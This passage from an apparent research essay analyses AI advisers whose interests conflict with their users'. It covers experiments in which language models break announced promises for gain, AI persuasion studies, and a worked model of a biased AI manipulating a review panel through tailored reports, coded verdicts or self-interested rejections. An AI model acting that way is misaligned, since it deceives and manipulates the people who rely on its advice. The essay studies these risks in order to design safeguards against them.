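He may be able to learn the bias from many reports, but not from a single one. If the best sizes average 0.50 and the model's reports average 0.58, the model is probably adding 0.08. This works only if he knows what the best sizes average or later finds out the right answers. Correcting the reports would be much harder if the model exaggerated more on some projects than on others.

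### Breaking promises

Language models look less reliable when they announce their planned actions than when they report information. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six simple games for three to five players. The players publicly announce an action and then privately choose one. In one game, players contribute tokens to a common fund, which grows and is then shared equally. A player who promises five tokens and gives none keeps the tokens and still gets a share.

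The models did something other than what they had announced in 56.6 percent of cases. In games with only two possible actions, they took more than 70 percent of the opportunities to gain by doing so. Some broken promises hurt no one. In another game, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go, and a model that announced it would stay home can sometimes go and benefit without crowding the bar. Shi and colleagues therefore separately counted the broken promises that benefited the model at the group's expense. Most broken promises benefited the model, but models varied widely in how often their broken promises also harmed the group.

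A major limitation is that the models didn't write their own promises. Shi and colleagues assigned them so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. That is plausible, but a model might refuse to make a promise it didn't intend to keep, or be more likely to keep one it had written itself. Assigning the promises may also explain why most models didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

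Messages that models write themselves can have quite different effects. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play the same game ten times. Without messages, a model changed its action from one round to the next 64 percent of the time. When each could first send the other a non-binding sentence, this fell to 19 percent, and both players chose the cooperative action more often. This doesn't contradict the finding on promises, because the study measured how steadily the models acted rather than whether they kept their word. But it suggests that distrust of models' promises in a single round shouldn't be extended to repeated interactions without testing.

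Lafky and colleagues found a similar contrast between facts and intentions in people. The students in their experiment revealed more than they would in equilibrium when they knew a fact the other side needed, but not when they announced what they were going to do. A model's candour about a fact is therefore weak evidence about whether it will keep a promise, and vice versa.

### An assigned bias and an acquired one

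In all these experiments on language models, the model's interests came from the prompt. Hasani Balyani and colleagues assigned a bias by writing a payoff formula with a number in it. With deployed advisers, the usual worry is a bias acquired in training, such as a habit of giving answers that please users or keep them engaged. The experiments may be weak evidence about biases of that kind.

One possible reason is that the payoff doesn't motivate the model at all. Cai and Wang also assigned biases to their students, but they paid them in dollars, which the students already wanted. A model gets nothing for scoring highly under the prompt's formula. It may treat the formula as part of the task description and add the bias because the task seems to require it. The reasoning models did understand the game, since they correctly stated both sides' ideal actions in 41 of 45 checks. But the instruction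 to maximise the payoff changed little, which suggests that they understood the payoff without being motivated by it.

An acquired bias also has no stated size. A model can add exactly 0.08 when the prompt gives that number, but if training has biased it towards large plants, it may be unable to detect the bias, and the distortion may vary from one project to the next. The bias might affect which facts the model mentions rather than a figure that a manager could correct. The reader also has less information, because he has no payoff formula and may not even know the direction of the bias.

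The results could therefore overstate or understate how honest models are outside the experiments. A model that openly adds an assigned bias to its reports might hide an aim it had acquired in training. Conversely, a model that breaks promises for points in a game might be scrupulous with real users, because it treats breaking promises as part of the game.

Simulations in which learning programs repeatedly play Crawford and Sobel's game come somewhat closer to an acquired bias, because the payoff shapes what the programs learn to say. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), cited by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, found that such programs tend to communicate less as the bias grows. But those programs are trained only on the game, so they can't show whether a language model trained to be honest would stay honest when it has a conflicting aim. A better test would train a bias into a language model, leave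 it out of the prompt, and have the model advise listeners in a setting where vague advice serves that bias.

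## Would endorsements limit an AI adviser's influence over human reviewers?

Schnakenberg's model is about human experts and voters. There appears to be no published experiment comparing how a voting panel responds to bare verdicts and to full reports from an AI adviser with a stake in the outcome. For now, the case for restricting such an adviser rests on the theory and on experiments that tested parts of it.

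Suppose three reviewers at a company, from legal, finance and operations, vote on proposals by majority. An AI adviser has analysed each proposal and knows how the proposal would affect each department. The question is whether the AI should write what it likes or say only "approve" or "reject".

The company can make two of the model's assumptions true. The first is that everybody hears the same message, which holds if the AI posts a single verdict on a shared page but fails if each reviewer can also consult it in a private chat. The second is that the proposal is fixed before the AI speaks. If staff know that the AI's verdict usually decides the vote, they will write proposals to get its endorsement, just as the two parties courted the engineer.

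The model's assumptions about the reviewers are harder to guarantee. Reviewers need to know roughly how much to believe the AI, but it is possible that nobody knows whether training has given it an interest in the outcome.

### What a bare verdict takes away

An AI that writes freely can give the legal team one reason to approve and the finance team another. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) suggests that people may be open to such tailored arguments. Participants facing a dilemma chose which AI adviser to consult. They picked one that favoured the opposite decision but argued from values they shared 40 percent of the time, one that agreed with them on both counts 31 percent of the time, and one that shared only their decision 29 percent of the time. These figures show which adviser people chose, not whether it persuaded them, but an AI trying to change a reviewer's mind should still argue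 from that reviewer's values.

A bare verdict also contains no factual claims, which seem to be the main source of AI persuasiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on British policy questions in text chats. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The gap was still 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place.

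The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages, roughly 50 words every minute and a half. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. The limit cut checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

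In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI with a 50-word limit still moved opinions by nearly 10 points compared with a chat about something neutral, or about 70 percent of what the unlimited AI achieved. An endorsement is much more restrictive, so it might remove more of the AI's influence. The study can't show how much influence would remain without any claims, because it didn't test a one-word message and it limited length and speed together.

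The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That decline would do little to protect a panel that votes the same afternoon.

These AI systems had instructions to persuade. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI without such instructions. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after chatting with ChatGPT-5.5, chatting with another person, or receiving no advice. They gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. From the reported figures, the AI's effect compared with no advice probably lies between a £10 drop and a £1 rise.

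The AI wrote eight times as many words as the human advisers, and people found it more trustworthy and convincing. A long, well-liked message therefore needn't change a decision. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, a model instructed to raise money for Save the Children increased donations by 21 percent of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 percent for professional fundraisers. The experiments differ in the model, the stakes and the charity, but the instruction to persuade seems the most likely reason for the different results. If so, restricting the message matters mainly when the AI has an aim of its own.

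Maier and colleagues also give a reason to worry about private chats even when the AI has no such aim. When they asked the model directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions, apparently because it adapted to each person. Three reviewers who each chatted with the same AI might therefore get different recommendations. A single verdict issued beforehand would at least be the same for all of them.

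### Do reasons help reviewers catch mistakes?

One objection to verdicts without reasons is that reviewers need the reasons to check them. If the AI gives three years of funding as its reason for approving a project, the finance reviewer may know that the money runs out after one.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 field experiment at MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. In it, 228 people screened 48 proposals for improving health care. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Rationales made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI on subjective criteria, but made no significant difference on objective ones. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

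Following the AI more closely didn't lead to better decisions. In a later account of the experiment, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that both groups with AI help outperformed the people who worked alone, but that rationales added nothing to quality. They may even have led screeners to reject more unconventional projects with high potential. (A blog post by Pan, in *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem*, says that AI help raised agreement by 19 percentage points and that rationales added another 5. The abstract of the later account gives the first figure as 19 percent and doesn't mention the second, so the 12-point figure is safer to rely on.)

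Screeners showed one sign of the checking described in the objection. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule the AI, especially if they had seen a rationale. It isn't clear that the rationale helped them find a mistake, since screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more to look for support for their view.

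GPT-4 is an old model now, but an experiment with its successor, GPT-4o, supports the same conclusion. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutrally worded explanation than when it gave none, but they weren't more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

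All these explanations were given in good faith. An AI pursuing a particular result could choose reasons that supported that result. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and others in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones.

This evidence weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. The participants were individuals making quick decisions, and many had no special knowledge they could use to check the reasons. A finance director with a week to study a proposal might do better. But even perfect checking wouldn't have helped A, B and C, because their adviser told them the truth.

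### A bare verdict also has influence

The recommendations without reasons also influenced the MIT Solve screeners. Screeners who had AI help, with or without reasons, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than people who worked alone.

A wrong verdict can also sway specialists. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose treatment plans, some after an AI had listed options to consider. They picked one of the listed plans 38.5 percent of the time with the list and 15.6 percent of the time without it. When the listed options were poor, the list still raised the share from 1.8 to 17.8 percent. When an AI advised clinicians to avoid a good plan, the share who chose it fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent.

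A two-word format may even be the best one for getting people to comply. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky study how much of an AI's prediction to show people who must decide whether a statement is true. They first measured how often people are right when the AI gives each probability, then used the resulting curve to work out the best format.

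Suppose people are right 60 percent of the time when the AI gives a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, and 85 percent of the time when it gives a 90 percent chance. If both cases are equally common, people who see the exact figures are right 72.5 percent of the time. The AI could instead report 70 percent in both cases. If people who see that figure are right only 70 percent of the time, merging the cases makes them less accurate. In general, showing the exact figures is best if the curve of people's accuracy against the AI's estimate bends upwards, so that the middle lies below the average of the ends.

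The measured curve bent upwards, so if people make all the decisions, they should see the exact probability. But in a second experiment, a "stoplight" with only three signals, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", did about as well, and both were clearly better than no AI help. These results support giving people a little more detail than an endorsement allows, though they come from an AI that reported its honest estimates and had nothing to gain.

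Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that the best format for a designer who wants people to follow the AI, whether or not this makes them more accurate, is a signal with only two possible values. Reducing the AI's advice to "approve" or "reject" could therefore make reviewers more likely to simply follow it. If the AI gives a case a 52 percent chance of success, a reviewer who sees only "approve" won't know that the case is close.

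Whether compliance is bad depends on what the reviewers know that the AI doesn't. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes merging an AI's signals into a few categories with carefully chosen boundaries. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the paper finds that two categories lead to better decisions than full disclosure when the AI already knows everything the human knows. In that case, people who depart from the AI's advice mostly add mistakes. The fact-checkers had useful information of their own, so they gained from knowing how sure the AI was.

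Coarse signals are also limited in how well they can correct people's mistakes. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows that a well-chosen format can do least to correct biased reasoning in the decisions where information is most valuable to a rational person.

### The three-person panel in numbers

Suppose a sound proposal gives each of three departments a payoff of 1. A flawed one gives one department a payoff of −5 and the other two 1 each. Each department is equally likely to be the one harmed, and only the AI knows which.

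In a weak batch of proposals, 40 percent are sound. Each department has a 20 percent chance of losing 5 on a proposal and otherwise gains 1, so it expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, and without advice the panel rejects them all. In a strong batch, 70 percent are sound. The chance of a loss falls to 10 percent, so each department expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and the panel approves them all.

An AI can do harm in the weak batch if it wants everything approved, and in the strong batch if it wants everything rejected. The table gives each department's average payoff in the worst equilibrium, assuming the reviewers know what the AI wants.

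| Voting rule | Weak batch, AI wants approval, free text | Same, endorsements only | Strong batch, AI wants rejection, free text | Same, endorsements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule, no AI | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Majority | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Any member can veto | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority, but legal can veto | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under majority rule, the weak batch works like the earlier example of A, B and C. An AI that writes freely gets every proposal passed by naming the department that would pay for it. Limiting the AI to endorsements prevents this.

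In the strong batch, flaws are too rare for the AI to scare two departments into voting no at once, so majority rule protects the panel even without the restriction. If a flaw cost 7 instead of 5, majority rule would not be enough. The AI could get two no votes by warning two departments at a time that one of them might have to pay, and each department would get 0 instead of 0.2. Restricting the AI to endorsements would prevent this as well.

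If every member has a veto, the AI can't get bad proposals approved, but it can easily get good ones rejected. It names the department that a bad proposal would hurt, and when a proposal is sound it names one at random. The named department has a 30 percent chance of being hurt, so its expected payoff is −0.8 and it vetoes. Limiting the AI to endorsements doesn't help, because it can still use "approve" to alarm legal and "reject" to alarm finance, as in the earlier example of two voters who must both agree. If it gives each verdict half the time, the alarmed department has a 20 percent chance of being hurt, so its expected payoff is −0.2 and it vetoes.

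Giving only legal a veto has the same weakness. The AI can still use one verdict to alarm legal and the other to alarm both finance and operations, who together can outvote legal.

A veto leaves the panel exposed even without these codes, which may seem far-fetched because they require legal to treat "approve" as a warning. Suppose everybody takes the AI's words at face value. The AI says "reject" for the 10 percent of strong-batch proposals that would burden legal, and also for another 25 percent that are sound but would compete with its maker's products. It says "approve" for the rest. After "reject", there is a 29 percent chance that the proposal would burden legal, so legal vetoes it. Finance and operations average 0.05 each instead of 0.4, because they lose many good projects and still bear the losses from the flawed ones that the AI lets through. Under majority rule, they would outvote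 legal and keep their 0.4.

If endorsements are the main safeguard, majority rule is therefore the better choice for this panel. It still does not prevent the harm to most members that arises when everyone knows one of them is safe.

An AI that wants only sound proposals to pass can identify them with a one-word verdict. Each department then averages 0.4 in the weak batch and 0.7 in the strong one, under any of these voting rules. However, the verdict doesn't show reviewers what needs fixing. Suppose the department that would bear the loss can repair the flaw for 1 if it knows in advance, which leaves it with 0 instead of −5. If the AI names that department, every proposal can go ahead, and each department averages 0.8 in the weak batch and 0.9 in the strong one. Restricting the AI to endorsements therefore halves the value of its advice in the weak batch.

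The biased AI is also less dangerous when flaws are repairable. The truthful announcements that left each department 0.2 worse off in the weak batch now leave it 0.8 better off. The restriction is therefore much easier to defend for a panel that can only accept or reject proposals than for one that can send them back for changes.

None of this protects a panel that wrongly believes its AI approves only sound proposals. An AI that wants every proposal approved will then say "approve" every time, and each department will lose 0.2 on average in the weak batch, the same amount it would lose from tailored reports. The reviewers should at least discover the mistake quickly, because an honest AI would approve 40 percent of a weak batch and so would approve five proposals in a row only about once in a hundred times.

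### What a designer has to settle

The company should keep the AI that judges proposals away from those who write them. Otherwise the AI can shape a proposal and then endorse it, and the endorsement rule covers only the endorsement. Using a different model for drafting may not be enough if the drafters can keep submitting new versions until the judging model approves one.

The company also has to decide how to treat the AI's silence. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) argue in *The Value of AI Advice* that an AI should withhold its advice when it expects the advice to do more harm than good, partly because experts spend time resolving disagreements with it. This makes sense if the AI shares the experts' aims, but in the weak batch, silence would give a biased AI the third message it needs to get every proposal passed. To prevent this, the company could count silence as "reject" or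 let someone other than the AI choose which proposals get a verdict.

Wolczynski and colleagues also assume that experts form their own judgement before they hear from the AI. A panel could do the same by having its members record a provisional vote before they see the AI's verdict. Members could still change their minds, but the provisional votes would show how often the verdict changed the result.

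If the same panel sees many proposals, the AI could also use the pattern of its verdicts as a code. The company can make this harder by sending proposals to different panels at random and not telling the AI which proposals a panel will see together.

The cut-off between "approve" and "reject" matters too, and the AI's supplier may not be the right party to set it. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) studies a supplier that shares liability for mistakes with a human reviewer, who must spend resources to examine a case more closely. The supplier does best by designing its advice around the point at which the reviewer would start or stop examining cases, even if this means giving the same message about cases that call for opposite decisions. Coarse advice can thus let a supplier influence when humans check, as well as limiting what the supplier can say.

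Finally, reviewers who get no reasons have to do all the checking themselves, and they need an incentive to do it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that this incentive becomes more expensive to provide as AI improves. If checking a proposal takes half an hour and one verdict in ten is wrong, a reviewer finds one mistake per five hours of work on average. If only one in fifty is wrong, it takes 25 hours.

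### What would test the idea

Existing experiments include most of what is needed to test this. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2024), in *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered an experiment in which loan underwriters see a binary AI signal, a probability, or no AI signal, and the cut-off for the binary signal varies. The experiment would also need a vote among people with different interests and an AI with an interest of its own.

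Groups of three could play the legal, finance and operations reviewers for real money, with the payoffs above. Some groups would get no advice, and others would get a bare verdict, a red, yellow or green rating, a written report that everyone sees, or private chats. Each kind of advice would come from an honest AI in some groups and from one designed to get every proposal approved in others. Half the groups with an AI would know its goal, as in the model, and half wouldn't, which is closer to how people use these systems. Comparing the two halves would show how much damage misplaced trust causes.

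The main measure should be the reviewers' average earnings, since agreement with the AI can be good or bad. But earnings are noisy, so even if every panel behaved exactly as the theory predicts, an experiment would need about 190 decisions with each kind of advice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between −0.2 and 0. It could detect the effect with far fewer decisions by measuring the share of weak proposals that pass.

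Suppose the reviewers know that the AI wants approval. If weak proposals pass with written reports but not with bare verdicts, Schnakenberg's mechanism works for AI advisers too. If they pass in both cases, restricting the AI to bare verdicts doesn't protect real reviewers. If they fail in both cases, either reviewers see through tailored advice or the AI isn't tailoring it.

To tell these last two apart, some groups should get reports from a script that always names the department that would pay. A language model might not find this strategy without help, since the models in *Truthful AI Advisors* mostly just added their bias to the truth. An experiment with only such models could make written reports look safer than they would be with a more strategic adviser.
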